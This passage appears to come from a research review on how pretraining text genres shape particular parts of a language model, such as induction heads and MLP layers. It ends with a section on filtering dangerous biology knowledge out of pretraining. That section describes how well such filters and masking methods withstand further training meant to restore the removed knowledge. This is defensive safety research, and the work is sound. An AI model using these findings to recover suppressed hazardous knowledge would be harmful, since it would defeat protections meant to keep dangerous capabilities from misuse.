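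They began with tiny two-layer models that had four attention heads per layer. The new tasks included addition, addition with the digits reversed, sorting, and "haystack", in which the model reads 30 marker-value pairs and then has to give the value for one marker. The table shows average accuracy over ten seeds.

| Starting weights | Haystack | Addition | Reversed addition | Sorting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
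| Random | 11.3% | 59.1% | 76.4% | 82.7% |
| Set, all weights | 18.9% | 53.4% | 44.6% | 93.5% |
| Set, attention only | 88.9% | 81.1% | 54.4% | 98.1% |
| Rule 110, all weights | 10.5% | 69.6% | 91.0% | 76.9% |
| Rule 110, MLP only | 8.7% | 63.1% | 70.5% | 77.1% |
| Set attention with Rule 110 MLP | 94.4% | 80.3% | 82.9% | 99.4% |

Transferring only the attention weights trained on Set worked far better than transferring the whole model. The effect was even stronger for Identity, where haystack accuracy was 18.8% after transferring all the weights and 99.0% after transferring only attention. Shinnick and colleagues conclude that the MLP layers had learned something specific to the first task that interfered with the second. This may be right, but the full transfer also used different starting values for the embeddings, the vectors that represent the tokens, which could also have contributed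 to the difference.

The evidence for useful MLP structure in these tiny models is weaker. Transferring all the weights from a model trained on Rule 110 improved reversed addition, but transferring only the MLP weights did worse than a random start, and the results varied widely between seeds. The model that combined attention weights from Set with MLP weights from Rule 110 had the best average over the four tasks, though much of its advantage came from the attention weights.

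The larger experiments are more convincing about MLP layers, and they reset the token embeddings in every condition. Jiang and colleagues trained models on procedural data and then on ordinary text or code:

| Second stage of training | Most useful weights to keep |
|---|---|
| Java code | Attention |
| Wikipedia articles | MLP |
| General web pages | MLP |
| Code with documentation | Both |
| Mathematics problems in words | Both |

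After training on just 2.1 million procedural tokens, a model needed only 55% of the usual web text to reach the same loss, and only 42% if it kept just the MLP weights. In the tiny models, shuffling the tokens within each procedural sequence removed the benefit, so the structure of the data was essential. Shuffling the trained weights within each layer removed most of the benefit for haystack and addition but left some of it for sorting and language modelling, which suggests that part of the gain in the latter two came from the sizes of the weights rather than their arrangement.

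These transfers are the most direct evidence that training data can leave useful structure in one kind of component rather than another. But they don't quite fill in the table of genres and components, because they show that Java benefits from attention weights already trained on a procedural task, not that Java itself mainly builds attention heads. The table's columns are also broad, since "attention" covers every head in the model. Identity requires the same copying as a Bi-Induct snippet, so training on it may well produce induction heads. Measuring prefix-matching scores between the two stages would show whether it does.

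Differences in the amount of data may explain why training on copying and sorting helped these models, while copying snippets raised the perplexity of Sabry and Belz's models. Procedural data equal to 0.1 to 0.3% of the later text was enough for a clear gain, and Jiang and colleagues found that adding more was not always better. Bi-Induct inserted an average of about one snippet for every four natural sequences over the whole run.

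### The same heads across sizes, seeds and corpora

Released models let researchers compare models larger than most could afford to train. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) followed several kinds of attention head in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, all trained on the same data in the same order. In most of these models, induction heads formed soon after two billion tokens of training. Successor heads, which raise the probability of the next item in a series, such as "Friday" after "Thursday", formed at about the same time. Name-mover heads, which copy the right name to complete sentences like "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", formed between two and eight billion tokens.

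Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, also varied the random seed, using nine seeds for each of four Pythia sizes between 14 and 410 million parameters. Trott measured how much each head attended to the preceding token in ten English stories. Strong previous-token attention emerged at around 1,000 steps, again about two billion tokens, in every size. The curves for different seeds of the same size had an average correlation of 0.99. Larger models developed this attention slightly earlier and reached higher peaks. The location of the heads was less predictable. In the smallest model, for example, the strongest head was in layer 3 for some seeds and layer 4 for others. Trott examined only where the heads attend, so some of them may contribute little to the predictions.

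All of these models trained on the Pile, so the agreement between them could reflect the corpus. Xu (2026), in *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, compared Pythia 1B with two models from the OLMo family. One, OLMoE, is a mixture of experts, in which each token passes through only some of the MLP blocks. Xu lists DCLM, a collection of filtered web pages, as the corpus for both OLMo models.

| | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE |
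|---|---|---|---|
| First checkpoint with three strong induction heads | 6 billion tokens | 23 billion | 20 billion |
| Checkpoint before that | 1 billion | 10 billion | None available |
| First checkpoint at which half the heads are attention sinks | 300 billion | 264 billion | 419 billion |

Induction heads formed within about the first 2% of training in all three models. The checkpoints are too far apart to give exact times, so the apparent differences in token counts are uncertain. OLMoE's heads, for example, could have formed at any point before 20 billion tokens. Attention sinks, which are heads that attend mostly to the first token regardless of the text, developed less uniformly. Their share of all heads jumped from 7% to 70% between 117 and 264 billion tokens in OLMo 1B, but rose gradually in the other two models.

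Pythia and OLMo 1B differ in too many ways for a comparison between them to isolate the effect of the corpus, though Xu reads it that way. Their architectures differ, OLMo 1B has twice as many heads per layer and trained on ten times as many tokens, and there is only one seed of each. The corpus label for OLMo 1B may also be wrong, since the Allen Institute for AI trained its early OLMo models on a mixture called Dolma. OLMoE processes about twice as many tokens per step as Pythia, and by Aoyama and colleagues' formula this alone would delay its induction heads by 30 to 55%, measured in tokens. A fair comparison also needs matching tokenizers, since the tokenizer affects how many repeated pairs the text contains. The two-layer models that Aoyama and colleagues used would be small enough to train on the Pile and on DCLM with everything else fixed and several seeds for each.

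Even with these confounds, the common heads clearly don't depend on anything peculiar to the Pile, because they form in every one of these models. Ordinary text lies well above the boundary for repeated pairs, which explains why. A map from genres to components is therefore unlikely to show any single genre as essential for induction heads. It would be more useful for components that form on one corpus and not on another, but comparisons of released models have not yet identified any. Attention sinks are the nearest candidate, but they develop differently in the two OLMo models, so the corpus alone probably doesn't explain them.

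### Heads that change jobs

Each column of the map should also be a part of the model that keeps its role during training, and individual heads often don't. In Pythia 160M, Tigges and colleagues found a name-mover head that formed after four billion tokens and abruptly stopped acting as one at 30 billion. The model's main successor head faded towards the end of training as another took over. The overall procedure for choosing the right name nevertheless stayed the same. In Xu's three models, only about a third of the heads that were induction heads either at formation or at the end of training were induction heads at both times.

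MLP layers may be steadier units to track than attention heads. *Time Course MechInterp* (Hakimi, Modarressi and colleagues, 2025) traced which parts of OLMo-7B contributed to factual answers, such as the capital of Canada, at 40 checkpoints and in the finished model. The number of contributing heads grew from 113 to 423 out of 1,024. Heads that contributed only to particular answers changed the most. Their overlap between the last of the 40 checkpoints and the finished model was only 0.2, although nearly two trillion tokens of training separate the two. The MLP layers kept their roles better, but the comparison favours them because the model has only 32 of them and each is far larger than a head. A layer can keep the same overall role while the neurons inside it change.

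A head may also remain part of the circuit after it stops looking like an induction head. Xu switched off heads that had lost their induction pattern and compared the results with switching off random heads in the same layers. Heads that had become attention sinks no longer mattered. But one head in OLMoE had begun attending to the earlier occurrence of the current token instead of the token after it. Switching it off lowered accuracy on an induction test by 3.1 percentage points, a large loss for a model that gets only about 4 to 5% of the answers right. Prefix matching would miss this head, so a column defined by that score alone leaves out part of the circuit that the training text built.

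## Training with and without a genre

Training otherwise identical models on different genres isolates the effect of genre better than comparing released models does. Several teams have done this, some with far larger models than most circuit experiments use, but they tested only what the finished models could do and did not examine their attention heads or MLP layers.

### Models trained on a single register

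Myntti and colleagues trained 19 models with 1.7 billion parameters, each on a different dataset for about 100 billion tokens. Twelve datasets contained a single kind of web text, five mixed several kinds in equal shares, and two were broad web samples for comparison. The first column of scores shows the average accuracy on nine benchmarks of commonsense, science and general knowledge. The second column shows the average when each of the 57 subjects in MMLU, one of the nine benchmarks, is counted as a separate test.

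| Training text | Nine benchmarks, equal weight | MMLU counted as 57 tests |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions, descriptions and opinion, mixed | 47.5% | 33.2% |
| Instructions and descriptions, mixed | 46.6% | 32.1% |
| Unfiltered web sample | 45.7% | 32.8% |
| Descriptions of things or people | 45.2% | 33.0% |
| Opinion | 44.7% | 31.8% |
| How-to instructions | 44.7% | 29.4% |
| Narrative | 44.1% | 29.7% |
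| Informational pages | 43.7% | 33.4% |
| News | 41.8% | 30.5% |
| Lyrics | 35.8% | 27.1% |

News did surprisingly badly for text that professionals write and edit, and Myntti and colleagues note that this result conflicts with 2025 work by de la Rosa and co-workers. Opinion, which includes reviews, blogs and sermons, did surprisingly well. A model trained on opinion alone scored within about a point of one trained on the unfiltered sample, and adding opinion to the mixture of instructions and descriptions raised the score by 0.9 points. Only one model was trained on each dataset, so a difference that small could be due to the random seed.

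All five mixtures beat the unfiltered sample. The unfiltered sample is more varied than the mixtures, so variety alone can't explain the result. It also contains a lot of advertising and machine-translated text, which produced two of the three weakest models. When the researchers added discussion forums to a mixture of five kinds of text, the score fell from 47.2% to 46.4%. Forums may be poor training text, but adding them also cut every other kind's share from a fifth to a sixth, and the researchers say they can't separate the two explanations.

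None of the 19 models was trained on everything except one register, so the study does not show which registers a model needs. It does suggest that what models learn from different registers overlaps a great deal. Between 2 billion tokens and the end of training, the model trained on opinion gained 10.3 points and the one trained on the unfiltered sample gained 11.6, so a model can learn most of what these benchmarks measure from opinion pages alone.

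The ranking also depends heavily on the choice of benchmarks. In the second column, where MMLU has 88% of the weight, informational pages move from the middle of the ranking to first place among the 19 models, and news overtakes both how-to instructions and narrative. Equal weighting makes more sense here, because the models average just under 30% on MMLU and guessing would score 25%. Any choice of weights still affects the ranking, since the how-to model beat almost every other model at physical reasoning and sentence completion but was among the worst at general knowledge. No benchmark tested poetry, so the low score for lyrics was predictable.

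### BERT with and without novels

Literary scholars have run a similar comparison for fiction. In *Generative AI & Fictionality* (2026), Roland and So trained two versions of BERT, an older language model that fills in a hidden word using the text on both sides of it. They trained one on 2 billion words of Wikipedia and the other on 1.5 billion words of Wikipedia and 500 million words from self-published novels.

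| Test text | Wikipedia only | Wikipedia and novels |
|---|---|---|
| New Wikipedia articles | 65% | 63% |
| New novels | 54% | 66% |

The model with novels was trained on a quarter less Wikipedia text, so its two-point loss on Wikipedia may have nothing to do with fiction. Even there, it was consistently better at predicting a couple of dozen words, including pronouns such as "you", "she" and "him", verbs such as "know", "want" and "asks", and words for possibilities, such as "could", "would" and "something". It was worse at predicting personal names, including Michelle and Ronnie.

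Roland and So argue that a model trained on novels learns to keep track of people, because a pronoun refers to someone the text has already introduced. This hypothesis suggests a component to look for, such as a head that attends from a pronoun to the person it refers to. A simpler explanation is that novels contain far more pronouns than encyclopedia articles, so the model got more practice at predicting them. The list also includes "scorer" and the pound sign, which have no obvious connection to characters. Replacing the novels with forum posts that contain as many pronouns would help separate the two explanations.

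### Unlearning a source

Retraining a large model once for every source takes a lot of compute. Zhao, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Deciphering the Impact of Pretraining Data on Large Language Models*, tried to avoid this by removing sources from a finished model, Llama-2-7B. Their method reverses training on the target text, adjusting the weights to make that text less likely. Whenever the model's predictions on other text get worse, the method trains it normally on other text until they recover. The process stops when the model predicts the target text as poorly as the original model predicted a shuffled version of it.

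The researchers had a model unlearn each of 48 datasets and tested the results on 31 benchmarks. Books, GitHub code and shell scripts affected the widest range of abilities. This was an early attempt to match sources to abilities, but unlearning a source is different from never training on it.

The stopping rule lets unlearning go too far. A model trained without Wikipedia's mathematics articles would still have learned English and some mathematics from other text, so it would predict those articles much better than shuffled fragments. Unlearning them raised the model's perplexity from 5.6 to 28.1 on mathematics articles and from 5.5 to 10.6 on physics articles. Zhao and colleagues take the increase on physics as a sign of how closely the two subjects are related. That may be part of the reason, but leaving a few thousand encyclopedia articles out of pretraining seems very unlikely to have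 raised perplexity on physics so much.

Unlearning also hides how well one source can replace another. Using it to remove research papers in economics, quantitative finance or statistics had almost the same effects across 19 abilities, with correlations above 0.95. Zhao and colleagues infer that these sources can largely replace one another. If so, training without one of them should do little harm, because the other two would teach the same things. Unlearning one can still do a lot of harm, because it damages the knowledge all three share. Unlearning also starts from a network whose circuits have already formed, so it can't show whether they would have formed without the source. Zhao and colleagues left training from scratch to future work.

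### Removing the examples of a construction

The most careful removal experiments come from linguistics, where the target is usually a single grammatical construction. In *Language Models Learn Rare Phenomena from Less Rare Phenomena*, Misra and Mahowald (2024) studied phrases such as "a beautiful five days", which are odd because "a" normally goes with a singular noun. They removed the 2,448 examples they found in a corpus of 100 million words and repeated other sentences to keep the number of tokens the same. A test item counted as correct only if the model preferred the right phrase to four corrupted versions, so guessing would score about 6%. Over three seeds, models trained on the full corpus averaged 70%, and models trained without the examples still averaged 47%.

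The models seem to have learned the construction from related phrases. Misra and Mahowald next removed phrases such as "a few days" and sentences that treat a plural measurement as singular, such as "Five miles is a long way to go". Models trained without these gave the unseen construction a much lower score. Removing more sentences at random lowered the score less. The related phrases mattered less when the training text included examples of the construction itself, so each kind of evidence could partly make up for the other's absence.

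Patil and co-workers removed examples of many constructions from the training text, one construction at a time. *Finding Structure in Language Models* (2024), which covers this work, reports that accuracy generally changed little. Yang, Bisazza and colleagues also found no consistent effect in models trained on 10 to 50 million words, about as much language as a young child hears (*A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument*, 2026).

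Oba, Oseki and colleagues (2024), in *Can Language Models Induce Grammatical Knowledge from Indirect Evidence?*, reached a more pessimistic conclusion. They added invented words to the training text and tested whether the model could use them correctly, such as by following a feminine noun with "herself". Sentences with the same structure as the test but different words helped in only about half of the seven kinds of test, even after 100 exposures. Sentences with a different structure rarely helped.

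The two studies disagree less than they appear to. Patil and co-workers tested rules that apply to familiar words, while Oba and colleagues tested whether a model could work out the properties of a new word from a few sentences. The new words were also artificial tags with no endings. When Oba's group used more natural invented words with ordinary plural endings, models scored 81% to 91% on three of the tests without having seen the words in training.

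If related text can teach a construction, removing that text should make a model worse at it. Sindlinger and colleagues did not test this for the indirect evidence they seemed to find with influence scores. In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran such a test with a different set of models. For each of 15 grammatical skills, they set aside the direct examples, ranked the remaining sentences by influence, removed the top 60,000 (about 2.5% of the corpus) and retrained from five different initialisations. For every skill and initialisation, this reduced accuracy more than removing random sentences of similar length and word frequency did, with a median difference of about 12 percentage points.

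Removing the evidence for one skill lowered accuracy on that skill by a median of 11.4 points, but on the others by only 0.3. For the five skills with enough direct examples to compare, removing 60,000 direct examples did less harm than removing the indirect evidence. So a filter that catches only direct examples may leave much of the useful text in place. The largest losses tended to be in skills the models had barely learned to begin with.

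Adding direct examples of a skill can improve it substantially even when removing them has little effect. In *Heterogeneity in Formal Linguistic Competence of Language Models*, Renduchintala and Bhatia (2026) replaced 1% of a small GPT-2 model's training text with synthetic documents targeting nine skills on which the model had scored below chance. The documents contained only about 3,000 sentences with the target construction for each skill. Eight of the nine skills improved, though two of them stayed below chance. The largest gain was on a rule about where words such as "ever" can appear in sentences with "only", with accuracy rising from 20.9% to 69.4%.

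Some of the smaller gains are uncertain because synthetic text unrelated to the target changed some scores by about 10 points. The added sentences also followed the same grammatical templates as the test. Even so, the large gains show that the model could learn these skills and that its usual training text had not taught them.

### From a change in behaviour to a component

If a model trained without code is worse at matching brackets, several internal changes could explain the lower score. The bracket heads may be missing, or they may have formed normally while a later layer makes less use of them. The lower score alone therefore doesn't show that code builds these heads. An unchanged score is just as ambiguous, because a different set of components may now be matching the brackets.

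Several components of a model often support the same task, as four first-layer heads do in a transformer described in *Spectral Probe-Circuits*. The intact model's accuracy is 84%. Switching off any one of the heads leaves accuracy between 60% and 83%, and switching off all four lowers it to 15%. If a genre had built only one of these heads, training without that genre might barely affect the score.

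The same behaviour can also depend on different heads in different subjects. Ortu and co-workers identified two heads in GPT-2 that favour the true answer to a question by suppressing a false one copied from the prompt. Multiplying these heads' attention to the false answer by five raised the share of true answers from 4% to 50%. *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"* (2025) reports that the same change was less effective for prompts about other subjects, where different heads seemed to matter. An average over many subjects would therefore mix the contributions of several heads.

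Another genre may also make up for the one removed. The clearest example comes from a later stage of training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) tests whether a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model can detect changes that researchers make to its activations. The score is the rate of correct detections minus the rate of false alarms, in percentage points. It was 14.4 with all eight kinds of training example, and between 8.3 and 14.2 when any one kind was removed. Training on code alone gave 8.3, yet removing code made almost no difference. The paper concludes that no single kind is necessary or sufficient, although training on multilingual examples alone gave 14.9, which looks sufficient by this measure.

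Finally, removing a genre changes the proportions of the others. If a genre makes up a share s of the corpus and the total number of tokens stays fixed, every other share grows by a factor of 1/(1 − s). For example, removing general web pages from the Pile would increase every other source by 22%. If a component then became stronger, the cause might be the extra code or court opinions. Not replacing the removed tokens avoids adding this extra text, but the model then gets less training.

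When Yang and colleagues removed certain questions from the corpus, transformers unexpectedly became better at judging where "wanna" can replace "want to". They suggest this happened because questions with "wanna" made up a larger share of what remained. The idea is reasonable, but the removed sentences were only about 0.3% of the corpus, and scores for this skill varied widely between seeds, so chance may be a better explanation.

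### The missing experiment

Connecting a genre to a component requires a removal experiment that also measures the components. For code, a first version could use five training mixtures:

| Mixture | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Everything | Baseline |
| No code, with all other sources scaled up | Effect of removing code |
| No code, with web pages filling the gap | Whether the choice of replacement matters |
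| No code or Stack Exchange | Whether Stack Exchange was standing in for code |
| No code, with artificial text that nests and repeats in the same way | Whether structure alone is enough |

Every run would use the same tokenizer, batch size, sequence length and number of tokens. At regular checkpoints, the researcher would measure how strongly heads match brackets, attend to the previous token or perform induction, then switch off the strongest heads to see whether the model relies on them. The researcher should compare heads with the same function, not the same position. Bracket heads are a better target than induction heads because induction heads form on nearly any ordinary text.

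With five seeds, this would take 25 runs. Dai and colleagues trained 270 models of 67 million parameters in about 5,700 GPU-hours, so 25 runs of that size would need roughly 530 GPU-hours. A literature search in December 2026 found no published experiment of this kind. The closest is the study by Dai and colleagues, which used matched controls and five initialisations but removed selected sentences instead of a genre and measured only accuracy.

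Part of the work may not need new training, because Yang and colleagues have released models that they also trained on Wikipedia and on a mixture that is mostly transcribed speech, with the same number of words and three seeds for each. At 50 million words, the Wikipedia transformers were better at forming questions (58.7% against 54.1%) and much worse with "wanna" (51.4% against 75.2%). The comparison isn't fully controlled, because each corpus has its own tokenizer and training could stop early. But the models are small, so it would take little compute to measure their attention heads and find out whether two such different genres produce the same components.

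## Removing dangerous knowledge from pretraining

Teams that filter dangerous text out of pretraining already run half of the missing experiment, and with much larger models. They train one model on all the text and another with a chosen subject removed, then compare the two models' knowledge. They select the text to remove by subject, using keyword lists and classifiers, without considering which heads or MLP layers it would have shaped. A map from text to components is worth building for this purpose only if it does something a topic classifier can't, so its value depends on how well the classifiers work.

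The usual target is dual-use knowledge, which has both beneficial and harmful applications. For example, parts of virology help vaccine makers but could also help someone build a weapon. Misuse is hardest to prevent with open-weight models, because a developer can't take back weights that people have downloaded or stop them from training the model further.

### Deep Ignorance

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters and the same architecture as Pythia. Each model trained on 500 billion tokens of web pages, then on a final 50 billion tokens with more instructional and specialised text.

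Their filter has two stages. The first checks each document for key terms that a language model extracted from 24,453 documents on sensitive biology. Documents with fewer than two of these terms, about 92% of the total, stay in the corpus with no further check. The rest go to a small classifier, fine-tuned on nearly 200,000 labelled documents, which predicts whether the text as a whole is about the unwanted subject. Because the classifier runs on so few documents, it used less than 1% of the compute needed for training.

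The researchers compared two versions, and neither used the classifier during the main phase:

| Version | Main phase (500 billion tokens) | Final phase (50 billion tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| Strong filter | Keywords only, 8.42% of documents removed | Keywords only, 9.36% removed |
| Weak filter | Same as the strong filter | Keywords, then classifier, 4.96% removed |

Most of the work therefore fell to a list of words, which discards about one document in twelve.

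Testing for the ability to build a weapon would be difficult and dangerous, so the researchers used a proxy called WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions about dual-use biology. A known flaw is that always picking the longest answer scores 46%, against 25% for random guessing, and the researchers had trained their unfiltered model only until it reached 50%. They therefore made two stricter versions. The first leaves out questions that three other language models could answer from the options alone. In the second, the model rates each answer without seeing the others. On the first version, the filtered models scored lower than the unfiltered model but higher than models protected by circuit breaking. On the second, the filtered models scored no better than chance.

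Circuit breaking alters a finished model to scramble its activations on harmful text. Despite the name, it doesn't involve finding a circuit in the sense used here.

O'Brien and colleagues found that filtering did no visible harm to abilities unrelated to biology: commonsense reasoning, reading comprehension and knowledge of the 53 MMLU subjects furthest from the removed text. But a keyword list this broad probably also removes a good deal of harmless biology text.

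The best argument for filtering is that its effects are hard to undo. A few hundred steps of further training can usually undo safeguards added after pretraining. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens of training on biology text, more than ten times as much as the safeguards they were compared with. Even further training on harmless Wikipedia articles undid circuit breaking, one of those safeguards, but it left the filtered models' scores unchanged. Still, 300 million tokens is less than 0.06% of the original training, which the researchers acknowledge isn't much in absolute terms. They expect that an attacker would find it harder to collect suitable text than to get enough computing power.

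Filtering doesn't help when the information is in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues generated 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers and gave the models the relevant abstract with each question. The filtered models answered well because they could still understand the text they were given. Circuit breaking did interfere with their use of the abstracts, so the two methods complement each other, but no combination withstood further training when the information was also supplied in the prompt.

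The team also tried replacing dangerous facts with false ones by adding documents rewritten with deliberate errors to the final phase of training. This worked no better than filtering, and further training on such documents often raised the filtered models' scores. The researchers suspect that text resembling biology helped the models guess. This makes the knowledge harder to trace, because a test score can depend partly on text that contains none of the correct answers.

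### Removing tokens instead of documents

A document filter keeps or removes a whole document. Suppose a 1,000-token article on indoor farming contains 20 tokens about infections from contaminated food. Keeping the article leaves those 20 tokens in the corpus, and removing it also loses the 980 harmless ones. A token-level filter can remove only the 20.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tested this using medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They aimed to remove medical knowledge while keeping closely related knowledge of biology, which is difficult to separate from it. They compared two ways of filtering a token. Loss masking leaves the token in the text but doesn't train the model to predict it. Removal also skips training on the token, but replaces it with a placeholder so the model never sees it. Masking preserves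 the context for the surrounding text, but the model may still learn something about the medical words from seeing them there.

The researchers varied the share of filtered tokens from 3% to 50% in models with 521 million parameters. For the same rise in loss on medical text, filtering tokens hurt performance on biology less than filtering documents did. Targeting single tokens also worked better than targeting whole samples in the experiments on induction heads, probably because in both cases the relevant material is scattered in small pieces through other text.

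Rathi and Radford express the effect of filtering as a slowdown, the compute used to train a filtered model divided by the compute an ordinary model would need to reach the same loss on medical text. For their largest models, with 1.8 billion parameters, the slowdown was 7,000-fold with token removal and about 30-fold with document filtering. Both figures grew with model size.

The 7,000 figure is probably less exact than it looks. The models ranged from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, and training compute in a series like this grows roughly with the square of model size, so the largest run used about 870 times the compute of the smallest. A 7,000-fold slowdown therefore seems to involve extending the trend to models smaller than any in the series. Other tests support the general result. The largest filtered models scored near chance on two medical exams, with a slight loss in biology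 and none in other subjects.

### What the SAE features do

This work is the clearest use so far of internal features in choosing pretraining data, but the features have a narrow role. To train a token classifier, the researchers first needed examples of medical and non-medical tokens, and labelling millions of tokens by hand was impractical. They used SAE features to produce the labels:

1. They took a published sparse autoencoder for one late layer of Gemma 2 9B, with about 16,000 features.
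2. One language model described what each feature responds to, and another judged whether the description was medical. After dropping features with unreliable descriptions, the researchers had 600 medical ones.
3. They labelled a token as medical if at least two of these features were active on it far above their average levels (four standard deviations).
4. They extended the label to neighbouring tokens on which at least one medical feature was active. This lets the whole phrase "insert the catheter" count as medical, and not just the last word.

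These labels covered a sample of 8.2 million tokens. The researchers used them to train a simple classifier on the activations of a small language model that reads text in both directions, then filtered the corpus with that classifier. Running the SAE on the whole corpus would have taken too much compute, and SAE features tend to be worse than simple classifiers at this kind of sorting.

The features come from Gemma, an already trained model that plays no other part in the experiment. They indicate what a token is about, but they don't show which text gave Gemma those features or which components of the new model would have formed from the medical tokens. The features also aren't essential, since the filters were only slightly worse when the researchers instead had a language model label whole sentences or documents and applied each label to every token in that sentence or document.

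The method uses interpretability to describe text, while a map of genres and components would use it to explain where parts of a model come from. Rathi and Radford acknowledge this gap. Their classifier finds tokens that contain medical knowledge as a proxy for tokens that make the model better at medicine, and they suggest filtering by influence as future work.

### Deciding in advance where knowledge will go

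All these filters depend on labels, which contain mistakes. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) reports that the biology filter in *Deep Ignorance* catches 98% of the target documents, but only 44% of the documents it flags are real targets. Changing how strict the filter is would either remove more useful text or let more dangerous text through.

Their alternative, Selective Gradient Masking, leaves the dangerous text in the corpus and controls which weights learn from it. Before training, the researchers reserve a few attention heads and MLP neurons in every layer for the unwanted subject. Call the reserved weights θ_f and all the others θ_r. What happens at each training step depends on the label:

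| Training text | Weights used to predict it | Weights updated |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as the unwanted subject | θ_f and θ_r | θ_f only |
| Labelled as safe | θ_r, with θ_f set to zero | θ_r only |
| Unlabelled | θ_f and θ_r | θ_f and θ_r |

In the first case, the researchers calculate the gradient for all the weights as usual, then set the part for θ_r to zero before the update. With plain gradient descent at learning rate η, the step is

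θ_f ← θ_f − η ∂L/∂θ_f, while θ_r stays the same

The second rule trains the rest of the model to work without the reserved weights, θ_f. When training ends, the researchers set θ_f to zero, which should delete the unwanted knowledge and little else. An earlier method, gradient routing, blocked gradients at the activations instead. This also disturbed the updates to other weights and let more of the unwanted knowledge leak into the rest of the model.

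The benefit shows up when some of the unwanted text is unlabelled. Shilov and colleagues trained models with 64 million parameters on children's stories in English and Spanish, treating Spanish as the unwanted subject. In each layer, they reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 2,048 MLP neurons for Spanish. In one test, they left a fifth of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After they zeroed the reserved weights, the model was as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens. By this measure, less than 1% of the unlabelled Spanish had leaked into the rest of the model, whereas a filter that missed the same text would have let all of it through.

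The likely reason is that labelled examples make the reserved weights specialise in Spanish, and unlabelled Spanish then trains mainly those weights. Gradients measured without masking partly support this. Spanish text changed the reserved weights much more, relative to their size, than the others. But the other weights received updates of similar size from both languages, so the direction of the updates must also matter. Leakage fell as models grew from 8 to 64 million parameters, which is promising, but the range is very small.

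A more realistic test used English Wikipedia, a model with 254 million parameters, and biology as the unwanted subject. The labels came from Wikipedia's own topic classifier, so some were wrong, and articles on medicine or chemistry could also contain biology. The test compared masking with a weak filter, which removed only biology articles, and a strict one, which also removed medicine, chemistry and environmental science. Masking removed more knowledge of biology than either filter and kept more knowledge of the neighbouring subjects than the strict one. It slowed the learning of general knowledge by about as much as a 5 or 6% cut in training compute would.

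The researchers then trained each model further to see how much biology text it needed to match a model that had never lost the subject:

| Method | Biology tokens needed |
|---|---|
| RMU, an unlearning method for finished models | 13 million |
| Weak filter | 85 million |
| Strict filter | 92 million |
| Selective Gradient Masking | 92 million |

Biology made up 3.7% of the 3.7 billion tokens in the corpus, or about 137 million. Models that had undergone masking or strict filtering therefore needed about two-thirds as much biology as the whole corpus contains, while the unlearned model needed less than a tenth. This is good evidence that masking removed most of the knowledge rather than just hiding it, but it comes from small models and from loss on biology articles. Shilov and colleagues also point out that dangerous text is probably much rarer in a real corpus than biology is on Wikipedia.

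The researchers chose the heads and neurons before training began, and the biology knowledge ended up in them. Text therefore doesn't seem to determine which components store what it teaches. The training procedure can assign that role to almost any of them, much as induction forms in different heads under different random seeds. If a map is made from one ordinary training run, where it places knowledge is an accident of that run, at least at the level of single components.

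### One model with removable modules

A developer may want to remove a model's knowledge of virology for the public and keep it for vaccine researchers. Filtering requires a separate training run for each combination of subjects. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) extended gradient routing so that a single run could serve all the combinations. The method is called GRAM, for gradient-routed auxiliary modules.

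GRAM adds small MLPs, called modules, alongside the main MLP in each layer, one for each specialist subject. The layer's output is the sum of the outputs of the main MLP and any modules that are switched on. During training on virology text, the main MLP and the virology module both contribute to the prediction. This training always updates the virology module but updates the shared weights only some of the time. Training on general text always updates the shared weights, and occasionally switches on a randomly chosen module so that the model learns to work with it.

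The researchers tested this in a model with 800 million parameters and four specialist subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for a company's private code. The corpus had 16 billion tokens of general text and about 40 million for each specialist subject. In the main experiment, the shared weights learned from half of the specialist batches, which Selective Gradient Masking doesn't allow for labelled text. Training the shared weights on these batches makes the model better at the specialist subjects but leaves some of that knowledge outside the modules.

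Roland and colleagues measured performance as a compute ratio. A ratio of 0.6 on virology means the model predicts virology text as well as an ordinary model does after 60% of its training. The ideal is 1 for subjects the developer wants to keep and 0 for the others. For five combinations of subjects, GRAM came close to five separately filtered models in both what it kept and what it removed, and the filtered models took five times as much training. GRAM's removal also withstood a small amount of further training about as well as filtering did.

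GRAM had a clear advantage when the researchers hid half the labels. The average ratio on subjects that should have been missing was 0.60 with GRAM and 0.85 with filtering. Filtering had to treat the unlabelled text as general text, so the model learned the subject anyway. With GRAM, the modules probably absorbed much of that knowledge, as the reserved weights did in the bilingual model, though Roland and colleagues haven't confirmed this directly.

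Even so, 0.60 is well above zero. Some of it comes from unlabelled text that leaked, and some from the general text, which teaches grammar, scientific style and neighbouring subjects. The researchers think the general text's contribution explains why removal became more effective as models grew, up to 5 billion parameters. A small model improves on virology papers mostly by learning English, which a filtered model also learns. In a larger model, more of the improvement comes from learning virology itself.

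Another way to get removable modules is to train a general model first and add a small set of weights for each subject afterwards. This did about as well as GRAM when the labels were complete and only one subject's weights were switched on, but it did worse with several sets on together. GRAM's modules could be combined freely, so one training run gives 16 possible versions of the model. Nobody has yet tested whether the separation survives the later training that turns a language model into an assistant.

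### A deployed model: Kimi K3.1 Pro

Companies have said much less about their own filtering. O'Brien and colleagues noted in 2025 that several leading developers mentioned removing harmful text from pretraining, but none explained precisely what they removed or how they measured the result. In October 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot published a before-and-after comparison for an open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro.

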